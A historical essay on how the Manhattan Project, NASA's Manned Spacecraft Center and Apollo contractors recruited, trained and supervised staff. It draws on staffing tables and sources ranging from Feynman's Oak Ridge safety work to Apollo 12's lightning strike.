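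The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more effective at causing fission. Feynman said that in water, perhaps a hundredth as much material could start a reaction that would kill people with radiation. The workers could not have caught the mistake, because no one had told them what the material could do.

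Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities of uranium, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found more hazards there, including boxes of uranium stored on both sides of the same wall. An officer relayed instructions that he should give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. The plant then set up small groups to make its own safety calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the equipment.

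This is also one participant's recollection, and Feynman enjoyed telling stories in which he came out well. But it is specific about what people didn't know and the danger that followed. Written steps were enough for routine work unless whoever wrote them had missed something, in which case the people doing the work needed to know enough physics to notice.

### What stayed with the theorists

Dividing up the arithmetic did not help until the problem had been put in a suitable form. In late 1943 the hand-computing group struggled with the gun bomb, because its oddly shaped pieces of uranium or plutonium made the movement of neutrons hard to calculate. The theorists did not find a form that the group could process quickly until the summer of 1944. Los Alamos was also short of housing, so it could not just add more people to do the calculations.

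Implosion also needed new numerical methods. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed the first in late 1943, and Peierls suggested another based on his work on blast waves in air. Neither method handled strong shocks well, so the two men kept working on the problem with Tony Skyrme of the British mission and the physicist Robert Richtmyer. They had to decide which parts of the physics to simplify, and a bad choice could make the result useless even if the operators followed every instruction correctly.

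Theorists also decided what to do with the results. Until late 1944 the laboratory favored a hollow sphere of plutonium, but the simulations indicated that it might collapse unevenly. In September the theorist Robert Christy proposed a solid core, which looked more promising. According to Lewis, the laboratory's leaders ordered detailed simulations of Christy's design and then chose it for the bomb.

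The soldiers improved the programs as well as following orders, and some had exceptional ability. John Kemeny, one of the machine operators, later helped invent the programming language BASIC. Many of the hand computers also had mathematical training. The case therefore shows that able people could learn the routine parts of a new scientific calculation quickly, but not how well less carefully selected people would have done.

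Even a good theorist could find a result hard to judge. Feynman was usually the one who could explain why a calculation had come out as it did, but one result was too complicated for him to explain. When he began to describe it to Fermi, Fermi asked him to wait, worked out what the answer should look like, and explained why.

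## Oak Ridge and Hanford: newly trained operators under industrial engineers

The soldiers who ran the punched-card machines at Los Alamos came from the unit with the highest average aptitude score in the Army. The production plants needed far too many people to choose them that carefully. Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with electromagnets, grew partly because in mid-1943 Oppenheimer tripled his estimate of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. The Tennessee Eastman Corporation, which ran Y-12, had 22,500 employees there by August 1945.

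Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan District in 1943, worried that the plant might need "hundreds or even thousands of PhDs", according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Tennessee Eastman instead trained young women, many of them just out of high school.

### The operator's job

The machines at Y-12 were calutrons, which the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed from his cyclotron. A calutron gave uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerated them through a vacuum tank and used a magnetic field to bend their path into a curve. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than ordinary uranium-238, so it follows a tighter curve and lands in a different collector. The radius of the curve is

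r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

where *B* is the strength of the magnetic field, *m* the mass of the atom, *V* the accelerating voltage and *q* the charge. The two masses differ by only 1.3 percent and the radii by about 0.6 percent. If the voltage rose by 1.3 percent, the uranium-235 would land where the uranium-238 was supposed to go. Somebody therefore had to watch the instruments constantly.

Ruth Huddleston, who was 19 when the war ended, sat on a stool and monitored the meters and dials on a tall panel. Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940* gives the job title as "cubicle operator". Tennessee Eastman taught each operator a specific procedure. If a needle moved a certain distance to the right, she turned a knob by a set amount. If something went wrong, she was more likely to call her supervisor than to try to fix it herself, according to the National Park Service (2023). Because she did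 not have to decide what the reading should be or work out why it had changed, she could be trained in weeks, while a physicist needed years.

The training included a false explanation of the work, which instructors presented as a formal lesson and marked as classified to make it convincing. In one version, the plant was making a gasoline catalyst that would extend the range of bombers. The calutron operators managed without knowing the real purpose of their work, although Feynman's soldiers at Los Alamos had contributed new ideas after learning what their calculations were for. The soldiers could use that knowledge to rearrange their procedure, while an operator had very little freedom to change hers.

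Oak Ridge used the same approach for a manual trade. K-25, a plant that enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, had to be airtight, and ordinary pipe welding was not precise enough. The project developed better techniques and opened a school to teach them to trainees, some of whom had never been welders.

### The contest between operators and scientists

The best-known story about Y-12 is that the young women produced more than Lawrence's PhDs. Nichols told it to the writer Stephane Groueff in January 1965 (*General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) and again in his 1987 memoir, *The Road to Trinity*.

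Lawrence brought about twenty people from Berkeley to start up each new unit. Once it was working, they handed it over to Tennessee Eastman's women operators. Nichols told Lawrence that the women's units were producing more than those the scientists were still running. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but the figures confirmed it. Lawrence said his people weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more.

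Nichols thought the women won because they were content to follow instructions, whereas a scientist who saw a needle move would bring it back, then wonder why it had moved and start adjusting things.

Nichols oversaw the plant and dealt with Lawrence directly, so he was well placed to know about the contest. But he gave the interview about twenty years later and did not mention a date, quantity of uranium or number of machines. He also believed that the average operator had less than an eighth-grade education, which is hard to reconcile with the recruitment of high school graduates. The National Park Service and the Department of Energy repeat the result and add that the women had a better touch on the dials, which may explain what Nichols saw but does not independently confirm it.

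The comparison that started the argument was also unfair to the scientists, because they had the newest units, which still had faults, while the operators had units that already worked. The contest may have corrected for this, but Nichols did not say whether the two sides used similar machines. Investigating a fluctuation also reduces output immediately, while the benefit comes later, if the investigation finds a fault that affects other machines. A short contest would therefore include the lost output but end before most of the benefit appeared.

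The story is therefore reasonable evidence that trained operators could run a working calutron about as well as its developers, and possibly better, but not that they could have got a new one working. The plant's production is stronger evidence that the training succeeded. These operators ran Y-12's 1,152 calutrons, which made 140 pounds of uranium-235 in 1944 and 1945, enough for one bomb.

### Experienced companies and graded jobs

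The Army hired companies that already had industrial organizations, so it did not have to build one from nothing. Managers and engineers whom Tennessee Eastman and DuPont transferred from their other plants trained and supervised the new recruits. The Army was choosing companies more than individuals, sometimes on little evidence. Nichols recalled visiting a possible supplier of compressors for K-25. Its managers talked about employees breaking down from overwork, and he thought they looked weak. The Army went to Allis-Chalmers instead.

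British physicists who reviewed the plans said American industry could not make enough compressors before 1947. Conant told the head of the British mission that a British scientist should not be judging what Allis-Chalmers could do. K-25 began operating in February 1945, so the industrial managers judged better in this case.

The companies also brought a way of deciding what each job required. Tennessee Eastman already used a complete job evaluation plan at its Kingsport plant, as Eastman Kodak did in Rochester. According to the Manhattan District, the company studied each job's physical and mental demands, required training, responsibilities, supervision and working conditions, then grouped jobs of similar difficulty. The groups rose in even steps from janitors, bus boys and trainees to the works manager. Each group had a pay range, so a supervisor could reward a good worker without changing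 the worker's job.

This system made rapid hiring easier because it described the work separately from the person doing it. Recruiters could look for people who met a grade's requirements, and supervisors could compare workers within that grade. Other companies operating plants at Oak Ridge adopted the same pay rates, which gave workers less reason to move between companies.

The exception was Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge. Most of its relatively few employees had a variety of duties, so it needed more versatile workers and paid somewhat higher rates. It followed DuPont's practice of paying trainees one rate and automatically raising them to the full job rate when they finished training. The difference between the two sites suggests that narrow jobs reduced the need for skilled workers only where a plant had enough identical work to fill those jobs.

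Experienced supervisors and engineers were harder to replace than operators. In 1944 the Navy lent the project up to 145 officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics. They filled posts in the plants and district offices until civilians could take over. The district normally would not reimburse a contractor for a salary above $9,000 a year, but it made about 150 exceptions so that companies could get design engineers, industrial specialists and managers. For comparison, a common laborer at Hanford who moved from construction to plant work earned $40 a week, or about $2,100 a year.

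### Turnover, dismissals and pay

Training is worth less if people leave soon afterward. The Manhattan District collected departure figures for three large groups of workers, each over three months. The bottom row of the table combines the rows above it to estimate how often workers were fired for poor work.

| | Hanford construction, April–June 1944 | Oak Ridge construction, February–April 1944 | Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge, January–March 1945 |
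|---|---|---|---|
| Workers leaving in an average month | 20% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Leavers who were dismissed | 25% | 33% | a little over 40% |
| Dismissals for absenteeism | 76% | 72% | 63% |
| Dismissals for unsatisfactory work | 24% | 28% | 23% |
| Dismissals for poor work per 1,000 workers each month | 12 | 16 | 6 |

At a constant turnover rate of 6.6 percent a month, a worker stays about 15 months on average, compared with five months at 20 percent. Tennessee Eastman could therefore expect a few weeks of training to be worthwhile, while a construction contractor had to hire people who already knew their trade or could learn it almost immediately.

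Plant jobs were more narrowly defined and so easier to do adequately, and the companies may have applied different standards, so the dismissal figures do not show that the plant's workers were twice as good as the builders. Still, few workers at Y-12 seem to have lost their jobs because they could not do them. Absenteeism accounted for 79 percent of Tennessee Eastman's dismissals of women, and unsatisfactory work for only 15 percent. For men, the figures were 50 and 29 percent, with security reasons accounting for the rest. The dismissed women included clerks and other staff as well as calutron operators, so the figures are only a rough guide to the operators.

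Half of the women who quit Tennessee Eastman said they were moving elsewhere, a category that included going home or joining a husband. At Hanford the most common reason for resigning was the worker's own illness, at 26 percent, and the district blamed excessive dust for a quarter of those cases. Only 2 percent of those resigning there mentioned wages, though another 14 percent were leaving for a different job.

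Most of these answers came from exit interviews, which the district introduced in August 1943. An interviewer asked each departing worker why he was leaving and, if he had a good record, tried to talk him into staying or taking another job on the project. Interviewers also met with dismissed workers to see whether another contractor could use them. Dismissed workers could not work on the same site again without the interviewer's clearance. If a worker quit while the project still needed him, his employer could refuse him a certificate of availability, and the refusal in principle kept him out of other work for sixty days.

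A change in hours at Hanford suggests that money mattered more than the interviews indicated. In August 1943 DuPont cut the construction week from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. Turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce trades, because a shorter week meant less pay. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, after which turnover fell and recruiting improved. The district concluded that longer hours, with the extra pay they brought, often worked better than exit interviews and large recruiting campaigns. This was not a controlled experiment, and by the time of the 1944 survey the longer hours may already have removed one cause of complaints about pay. But what workers did is better evidence than the reasons they gave an interviewer who was trying to keep them.

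The district let contractors pay enough to avoid poor workers, but contractors needed approval for their wage scales, and federal controls generally limited increases to 15 percent above January 1941 rates. The controls still allowed large differences between places. Common laborers at Hanford started at $1.00 an hour because nearby farms paid at least that much, while those at Oak Ridge got 57.5 cents after a raise in mid-1943. Skilled tradesmen at Hanford also received a bonus equal to the cost of their journey there after three months of good attendance, and could earn it again after another three. The district considered the bonus very successful, though it rewarded attendance rather than skill.

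In 1943 the project had first claim on job applicants in the southern states. This grew into a national system of labor priorities, in which the project had the highest rating by June 1944. Nichols said that the Army recruited for Oak Ridge east of the Mississippi and for Hanford west of it, so that its own sites would not compete. Hanford still relied heavily on recruiters who traveled from town to town. They made nearly nine in ten of its hires in one month at the end of 1943, and the employment offices made the rest. Priority let the project see more candidates, but with a fifth of the builders leaving every month, it probably could not turn many away.

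### DuPont's extra fuel channels

At Hanford the most important check on quality was a review of the reactor design. Physicists under Arthur Compton at the University of Chicago had worked out how to make plutonium in a reactor, and DuPont had to turn their ideas into a plant. In an earlier session of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, Nichols recalled that Fermi, then at Chicago, complained that DuPont was too slow and wanted everything justified. Fermi said that if Compton would hire the labor and buy the bricks, he would tell people where to lay them. Compton was tempted, but when Nichols replied that he himself could design the roads and the waterworks, Compton laughed and decided to stay with DuPont.

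Nichols thought most of the physicists had no idea what engineering involved. Some assumed that separating plutonium from uranium would be easy because the chemistry was possible in theory. He put the cost of the separation plant at $200 million.

None of DuPont's engineers had ever built a reactor, so the company sent Crawford Greenewalt to work with the Chicago scientists and get their approval for the design. His main contact was Eugene Wigner, a physicist who also had engineering training. DuPont also hired the physicist John Wheeler because it wanted expert advice from someone loyal to the company.

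The scientists' design had about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel, arranged in a rough circle across the face of a graphite block. DuPont added 504 more to fill the corners, for a total of 2,004. Historians usually credit George Graves, a DuPont engineer, with insisting on the larger number. Wheeler had also warned that some fission products might absorb neutrons and weaken the reaction, though he expected the effect to be small unless one of them was an exceptionally strong absorber. Some of the Chicago physicists considered the extra channels a waste of time and money.

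The first reactor started up in the last week of September 1944. It ran normally for some hours, then gradually lost power and shut down. Several hours later it could run again, but it soon lost power in the same way. Wheeler and Fermi helped trace the problem to xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon in a little under seven hours. The xenon absorbs neutrons very strongly, so as it accumulated, too few were left to sustain the chain reaction. Half of any quantity of xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, which explained why the reactor could run again after being shut down for several hours.

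Putting uranium in the additional channels supplied enough extra neutrons to overcome the loss, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. It could not have done so with only 1,500 channels, and adding more to a finished reactor would have meant cutting through the graphite and shielding and extending the cooling system.

If DuPont had kept to the smaller number of channels, all the reactors would have had the same fault, because the company had insisted on building them identically. The scientists wanted each one to be different. A company representative asked Nichols whether he wanted plutonium or wanted "to advance the art", and the Army chose plutonium. Using one design saved engineering work and let the staff apply what they learned at one reactor to the others.

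Nobody at DuPont had predicted how strongly xenon would absorb neutrons, but the margin, a general precaution, happened to be large enough. A fair assessment would also count the time and money DuPont spent on precautions it never needed, which no one seems to have added up. But DuPont did not build extra of everything, since it originally planned four reactors and later told Nichols that three would probably be enough.

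The case supports having experienced engineers review the work of brilliant scientists, especially when the engineers can insist on changes. It does not show that engineers could have replaced the scientists, because the project needed physicists to explain what was wrong with the reactor before it could use the margin DuPont had built in to fix it.

### What had to come before routine work

The operators at Y-12 also depended on specialists to solve problems that no procedure covered. When the plant started up in November 1943, its magnet coils short-circuited. Groves had a magnet opened in December, and workers found rust inside. The Army had to send the magnets back to the manufacturer for cleaning.

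The yield was also very poor at first, with only about one part in 5,825 of the uranium feed emerging as finished product. Much of the rest ended up on the inside of the equipment, and efforts to recover it helped raise the yield to 10 percent of the available uranium-235 by January 1945. An operator whose job was to keep a needle in place could not have made that improvement, which came largely from better handling of the material.

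Making the work routine let Tennessee Eastman run more than a thousand complicated machines with people it could find and train quickly. It also freed scarce physicists for work only they could do and made the loss of any one operator much less serious. But Lawrence's team still had to break in each new unit before the operators could take over, and, as Segrè's and Feynman's visits to Oak Ridge had shown, a mistake in the instructions could endanger everyone who followed them. The plants could use less experienced workers for most jobs only because experts had already found a process that worked, decided which readings mattered and stayed close enough to help when the instructions failed.

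## NASA's own engineers: an experienced core and many new graduates

NASA began with engineers who already worked for the government, whereas the Manhattan Project's plants got most of their experienced supervisors from industrial companies. Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration* reports that NASA took over nearly 8,000 employees on its first day, October 1, 1958, from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal agency that ran aircraft research laboratories. A few dozen people, mostly from NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, became the Space Task Group, whose job was to put an American into space.

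Robert Gilruth, a Langley engineer, led the group through Project Mercury, the first American program of crewed spaceflight. The group was renamed the Manned Spacecraft Center, and NASA's *Personnel* lists him as its director from November 1, 1961. The center moved to Houston in 1962. It managed the Apollo spacecraft, trained the astronauts and ran Mission Control.

### A staff that more than doubled in a year

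The table uses staff figures from *Personnel Growth*. Parentheses mark an interpolated number. The last column gives the minimum share of scientists and engineers who had joined in the previous twelve months, calculated as if nobody had left.

| Date | Scientists and engineers | All staff | Scientists and engineers with less than a year there |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1958 | 35 | 45 | |
| December 1958 | (175) | 200 | |
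| December 1959 | 266 | 508 | 34% |
| December 1960 | 329 | 668 | 19% |
| December 1961 | 470 | 1,152 | 30% |
| June 1962 | 799 | 1,786 | 56% |
| December 1962 | 1,254 | 2,392 | 63% |
| June 1963 | 1,514 | 3,345 | 47% |

Between December 1961 and December 1962, the number of scientists and engineers at the center rose from 470 to 1,254. At least 784 of the 1,254, or about 63 percent, were therefore new. The share would be higher if the center also had to replace people who left. If one in ten of the original 470 had left, 831 would have been new, or 66 percent.

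There were therefore at least five newcomers for every three people who had been there a year earlier. Many of the longer-serving staff had worked on the same program, Mercury, which occupied nearly the whole group until 1961. Mercury's NASA staff peaked at 850 in January 1962 and fell to 400 by July 1963. This freed hundreds of people for Apollo and for Gemini, the two-man flight program between Mercury and Apollo, just as the newcomers were arriving.

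### Experienced teams from Langley, Avro and the Army

The Langley engineers came from an institution that valued technical competence and peer review. Many had launched models on rockets to test them at high speed. Kraemer thinks NACA's informal, collegial laboratories were poorly prepared for rapid growth, so the engineers' experience was more useful for designing a spacecraft than for running an organization of thousands.

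The Space Task Group soon added a team from Canada. In February 1959 the Canadian government canceled the Arrow, a supersonic fighter that Avro Canada was building near Toronto, and the company laid off thousands of workers. NASA hired about 25 of its engineers that spring and a few more later. The Space Task Group had about 225 scientists and engineers in June, so the Avro engineers made up roughly one in nine. James Chamberlin, who had led the Arrow's technical design, later managed Gemini, and John Hodge became a flight director. NASA could judge these engineers by their work on an advanced aircraft that had already flown, and it did not have to hire them away from another American employer.

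The largest transfer came in July 1960, when NASA took over 5,367 civil servants from the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama, increasing NASA's staff by about half. They formed the Marshall Space Flight Center under Wernher von Braun, whose core of German engineers had developed the V-2 missile during the Second World War. The Army group was used to developing rockets itself rather than contracting the work out. Marshall took charge of the Saturn rockets that would carry Apollo.

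NASA also borrowed military officers, usually for three years each. Levine says that when NASA began, only officers who had worked on weapons had experience with the kind of projects it expected to run. NASA had 77 officers on loan at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966. They did not count against the limit on its civilian staff.

Kraemer writes that a little over 80 percent of NASA's engineers and scientists in the 1960s and 1970s had the experience of NACA, the Army missile agency or the Navy's laboratories in their "corporate memory". That figure describes the origins of NASA's centers better than the backgrounds of their staff. The old NACA laboratories and Marshall had 82 percent of NASA's employees at the end of 1960, but by Levine's figures the number of scientists and engineers at the agency then rose from 5,800 in mid-1961 to 14,300 in mid-1966. Even if all 5,800 had come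 from older organizations and stayed, they would have made up only about 41 percent of the 1966 total.

### Civil service grades and exempt posts

NASA had to pay most of its staff on the federal government's scale of numbered grades, which ended at GS-18. A 1949 law limited the number of posts in the top three grades. Industry paid more, and between January 1955 and early 1960 NACA and NASA lost more than 250 experienced people in grades GS-11 to GS-16. They had served a median of 11 years, and 73 of them went to three companies.

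In 1949 Congress gave NACA ten better-paid posts so that it could recruit senior people. NACA's leaders decided to fill them from within, because they thought anyone they could attract from outside would probably be less able than their own branch chiefs, who might resign if a weaker newcomer earned more. This was an early and unusually frank judgment about the quality of new recruits, but it applied only to senior posts at the salaries NACA could offer.

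The law that created NASA let its administrator fill 260 posts outside the civil service rules, paying up to $19,000 a year for most and up to $21,000 for ten. Congress raised the number to 290 in 1960, mainly for the senior people coming from the Army, and to 425 in 1961 for the Moon program. Webb asked for 750 in October 1962, but the Bureau of the Budget refused. NASA then asked the Civil Service Commission to approve top-grade research posts one by one, and had just over 700 people in the top grades by mid-1966.

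A growing number of senior posts can mean that an agency is giving high grades to less able people. The commission's chairman, John Macy, warned Webb in August 1966 that the increase was hard to justify when NASA's program was not changing much. But one of Macy's senior staff told him that NASA's top posts had "the least water in them" of any agency's. The exempt posts seldom made up more than 2 percent of NASA's workforce, so they mattered more for finding managers than for the quality of most recruits.

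In 1962, NASA began using its own hiring examination for most of its professional jobs. Its staff set much of the content, gave the test and scored it, while each center largely ran its own recruiting. Levine concludes that NASA had almost complete control over whom it hired. It could look for skills that a general civil service test would miss, but it could also have lowered its standards without much outside scrutiny. Passing the examination is therefore weak evidence of ability.

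### Where the recruits came from

NASA counted someone as a scientist or engineer only if their job required a four-year college degree in a relevant subject. Levine's figures show that most of the people NASA hired already had a job.

| Previous place of newly hired scientists and engineers | 1961–62 | 1963–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32.4% | 40.8% |
| Federal government | 40.1% | 28.9% |
| College or university | 23.8% | 23.3% |
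| Other | 3.7% | 7.0% |

New graduates made up 22.1 percent of NASA's hires in 1961–62 and 20.8 percent in 1963–64. If Houston hired in the same proportions as the rest of NASA, about 173 of its 784 newcomers in 1962 came straight from college. That would be roughly one in seven of its scientists and engineers at the end of the year.

The number of new graduates among the newcomers makes a big difference to the burden on experienced staff. Suppose, for illustration, that each new graduate takes up a quarter of an experienced engineer's week. Helping 173 graduates would then have used 9 percent of the time of the 470 people already there. If all 784 newcomers had needed as much help, they would have used 42 percent. Engineers from industry still had to learn about spacecraft, so the true burden was probably between these figures.

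NASA knew little about some of the graduates it hired. ERE's *Recruiting for Apollo* says the agency contacted every college with graduates in electrical or mechanical engineering, and hired many people without meeting them, based on their grades and major. Two students who did visit the launch center in Florida received telegrams within a week offering them GS-7 jobs at $7,729 a year. William Reeves told NASA (2009) that he became an Apollo flight controller after two phone interviews. He was about to graduate in electrical engineering but "had absolutely no idea what an electrical engineer did".

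Few of the controllers seem to have had distinguished academic backgrounds. One former controller told the Associated Press (2019) that almost all of them had only a bachelor's degree, from an average college or university. This is one man's impression, and a degree from a famous university might not have been a better predictor of how well someone would do this work.

School records could also be misleading. NASA's history of its Apollo-era engineers includes Paul Dussault, who got failing grades throughout high school and calculated how many days he could miss without being held back. The University of Illinois, which then took students regardless of their grades, admitted him. He joined Marshall in 1960 while finishing a master's thesis on orbits, and later did doctoral research at Stanford on a satellite that could relay signals from the far side of the Moon. But the history is based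 on interviews with people who made careers at NASA, so it can't show how many recruits with similar records did badly and left.

The agency also drew on only part of the country's potential talent. Levine describes its 1960s workforce as mostly white and male, especially at the higher levels.

### Complaints about a talent drain

Journalists, scientists and members of Congress accused NASA of taking engineers and scientists from more important work. Levine puts the share of the country's engineers and scientists needed by NASA and its contractors at 0.7 percent in January 1960 and 5.4 percent in January 1965, based on national estimates. He points out that the United States had no policy for dividing its scientists among different uses, so nobody could say what share was too large.

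The critics have a better case when his figures are compared by growth. The national total rose by about 385,000 over those five years, and NASA's requirement rose by about 76,000, a fifth as much. The national figures are rough because they come from a straight line between an estimate for 1960 and a projection for 1970. Many contractor engineers must also have moved to NASA work without changing employers. NASA's own scientists and engineers were less than 1 percent of the national total in 1964, so most of any drain came through its contractors.

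By contrast, the Bell Report, a 1962 government review of research contracting, warned of "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own laboratories, partly because contractors were hiring away their staff. Webb helped prepare the report, which recommended better pay and working conditions. Congress raised federal salaries that year, but Kraemer doubts that the recommendations had much effect overall.

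The supply of engineers was also growing. Besides the GI Bill, Kraemer credits military officer training at universities, programs that combined study with paid work, and draft exemptions for engineering students and government engineers. The exemptions gave young men a reason unrelated to pay to choose NASA.

### Mission rules and simulated failures

Flight controllers monitored a spacecraft's data from the ground and advised its crew, sometimes with only seconds to decide. *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*, by Kranz and Covington, describes how new controllers learned to do this. Eugene Kranz, a flight director, had helped to build the system it describes.

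Much of the controllers' training was writing the documents they would later use. They collected engineering drawings from the spacecraft's manufacturers and turned them into a handbook with a diagram of each system, showing its power sources, instruments and controls. This took weeks or months, taught them what the hardware could do and sometimes exposed a flaw in the design. They also wrote the procedures for their own positions, so unlike the calutron operators at Oak Ridge, they had to understand the systems well enough to write the instructions for them.

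The most important of these documents contained the mission rules, which set out what to do if something failed. One rule covered the lunar module's final descent to the Moon. For the first five minutes, the module had enough descent fuel left to return to orbit, so the crew should normally abort after a serious failure. After that, it was usually safer to land and take off again about two hours later. The delay gave everyone time to study the problem, and the crew could then use the normal ascent procedure, which they had practiced most. They would still abort late in the descent if a failure threatened their ability to land, take off or stay alive.

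Agreeing on a rule could take months. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) gives an example from Apollo 11. Planners found that at some landing sites, controllers on the ground would lose the lunar module's data between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The spacecraft office rejected hardware or software changes because of their weight, cost and effect on the schedule. The astronauts thought voice contact would be enough, but the controllers wanted the crew to turn the spacecraft to point its antenna in a better direction. Simulations then showed that the controllers could manage without continuous data, as long as they had enough at each point where they had to decide whether to continue. Under the final rule, the crew would abort if the controllers lost the data early in the powered descent but continue if the spacecraft was already close to the surface.

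The rules also settled who could make a decision. Keyser argued that a delay caused by unclear authority could be as disastrous as a wrong action. Flight controllers, astronauts and managers agreed on the rules before launch. During the mission, the flight director could take any action needed to complete it successfully. Specialists in a support room assisted each controller in the main room. During Gemini, Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations in Houston, forbade a mission director from headquarters in Washington to intervene because the mission director had not trained with the team.

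Simulations began two or three months before launch. Computers sent false spacecraft data to Mission Control, and the astronauts took part from their own simulators about 70 percent of the time. The trainers introduced failures without warning. One of them, Dick Koos, had worked on anti-aircraft systems for the Army, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Twenty People Who Made Apollo Happen*. If a rule proved wrong in a simulation, or the controllers could not apply it in time, they rewrote it and tried again. Four teams split the main phases of the mission, so each could practice its own part more often without working longer hours.

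Controllers also took classes, studied self-teaching texts, used cockpit trainers and attended design reviews. Kranz and Covington do not mention a final examination or certificate, so the simulations seem to have been the main test of readiness. They tested a person's ability to do the job much more directly than a college transcript or a telephone interview did, and mistakes in them did no harm.

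Kranz and Covington say that the teams had discussed, documented and simulated about 80 percent of Apollo's in-flight problems before they happened. Keyser also says that about 80 percent had a planned response. Neither source gives the number of problems, and the figure counts minor and dangerous faults equally. It is good evidence that the preparation was relevant, but it does not show how well the controllers handled the other 20 percent.

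Apollo 12 is better evidence of their ability under pressure. Lightning struck the spacecraft 36.5 seconds after liftoff in November 1969 and disconnected all three fuel cells, its main source of electricity. Controllers also lost most of the electrical data they needed to find the cause. John Aaron, the controller for the electrical system, asked the crew to switch to a backup unit that processed the data. The readings returned 98 seconds after liftoff and showed Aaron that the fuel cells were disconnected. The crew had all three working again by 171 seconds.

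### How old the controllers were

Popular accounts differ on the average age of the Apollo 11 flight controllers. Space Center Houston's *Photo Gallery* gives 28, FOX 26 Houston's *In their own words* (2019) gives 26, and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Apollo 11 Mission Control* gives 32.

The figure of 28 has the clearest origin. On the night of the splashdown, H. David Reed, a flight dynamics officer, collected the signatures of everyone in the control room and the back room and asked their ages. He described this decades later in *Is America's Space Administration Over the Hill*. His count covered whoever was there that night, including support staff, so the average age may differ from that of the controllers at the main consoles.

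An average of 26 is hard to believe because Spencer Gardner, who was barely 26 during the landing, was one of the youngest controllers on duty, according to TribLive. Kranz, who was 35, said he was the oldest there. Those ages are consistent with an average of either 28 or 32, but Reed's figure is better supported because he asked people directly.

The article that quotes Reed also gives the average age of NASA civil servants in May 2009, which was 47. That comparison exaggerates how much NASA had aged, because it compares one control room with an entire agency. The controllers of 1969 also had experience. Someone who finished college at 22 and was 28 at the splashdown could have joined NASA in 1963, in time to work on every crewed Gemini flight. According to American Spacecraft's *This Is Mission Control*, every member of the operations team had taken part in earlier testing and flight operations.

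### Less experience or less ability

The average scientist or engineer in Houston had much less experience at the center at the end of 1962 than a year earlier, according to the staff figures. The evidence that later recruits were less able is much weaker. The share of hires who came straight from college hardly changed between 1961–62 and 1963–64, and the share from industry rose, so NASA does not seem to have run out of experienced applicants. A proper comparison of ability would need examination scores or supervisors' ratings by year of hiring, which no historian seems to have compiled.

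NASA knew less about its later recruits. Gilruth had worked with many of the first members of the Space Task Group, but NASA knew some later recruits only from their applications. Hiring from applications probably let in more people who were unsuited to the work, even if the average recruit was as good as before. Simulations could reveal weak flight controllers before they worked on a mission, but engineers in other jobs had no such direct test. The success of the flights is therefore better evidence of the quality of the trained controllers than of everyone NASA hired.

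Inexperience also mattered less because Apollo took so long. Someone hired at the end of 1962 had more than six years to learn the work before the first landing. Aaron joined NASA in 1964 as a new graduate of a state college in Oklahoma and had worked there for five years when lightning struck Apollo 12. At Los Alamos, a scientist who arrived when the laboratory opened had a little over two years before the first bomb test.

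## Apollo's contractors: inspection, supervision and the 1967 fire

Companies made most of Apollo's hardware, so the program depended mainly on people NASA had not hired. NASA tried to control the quality of their work through contracts, reviews and inspections. Those controls failed in January 1967, when a fire killed three astronauts in a spacecraft built by North American Aviation, which was also making the Moon rocket's second stage and main engines.

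### Buying labor and keeping the skill to judge it

*The Program Management Concept* gives Apollo's size and Kennedy's deadline as the reasons NASA contracted out most of the work. The Saturn V rocket alone had four main suppliers (Boeing, North American, Douglas and IBM) and more than 250 subcontractors. NASA's purchasing actions rose from roughly 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965. Its staff grew more slowly, so each employee had roughly twice as many purchases to oversee.

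This was a big change for engineers from small government laboratories. Owen Morris, who later managed the lunar module, was used to knowing nearly everyone on a project and settling most things in person. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the record of a discussion among former Apollo managers, he said that communication among tens of thousands of people was probably the biggest challenge. Christopher Kraft pointed out that he and his colleagues already had some experience, having worked with aircraft manufacturers for years and learned about contracts during Mercury.

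NASA still needed people who could tell good work from bad. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center did not trust North American's second stages, so they took apart every one that arrived to inspect it, which almost stopped production. Webb told them to trust American industry. At a meeting about the dispute, one of the engineers held up a rag and said they found things like it inside the stages. They compromised on a "10 percent rule", under which NASA would spend a tenth of its funding on keeping its own expertise and checking its contractors. The rule guaranteed money for supervision but did not ensure that supervisors would look for the right things.

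### Program offices, outside monitors and inspectors

George Mueller, a missile engineer from industry, took over NASA's human spaceflight programs in 1963. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he divided the Apollo office in Washington into program control, systems engineering, testing, flight operations, and reliability and quality, and told the centers to organize their offices the same way. He also recruited Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile program. Phillips brought about 20 officers with him to fill key posts. NASA was hiring managers who had already controlled the cost and design of a large missile, much as the Army had relied on DuPont's experienced managers at Hanford.

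Webb wanted outside monitors as well. In 1962 NASA hired General Electric to assess reliability, build equipment for testing the spacecraft and help fit the whole vehicle together. The contract eventually called for almost a thousand people. The centers welcomed the test equipment but did not want a company telling government engineers how to assemble their vehicles. A General Electric manager recalled that Houston considered his people "Headquarters spies", and Houston's Apollo manager warned the company to do nothing without an approved work order. Bellcomm, a smaller engineering company that AT&T set up to advise headquarters, met the same suspicion, and Houston complained that it sometimes gave Washington outdated information.

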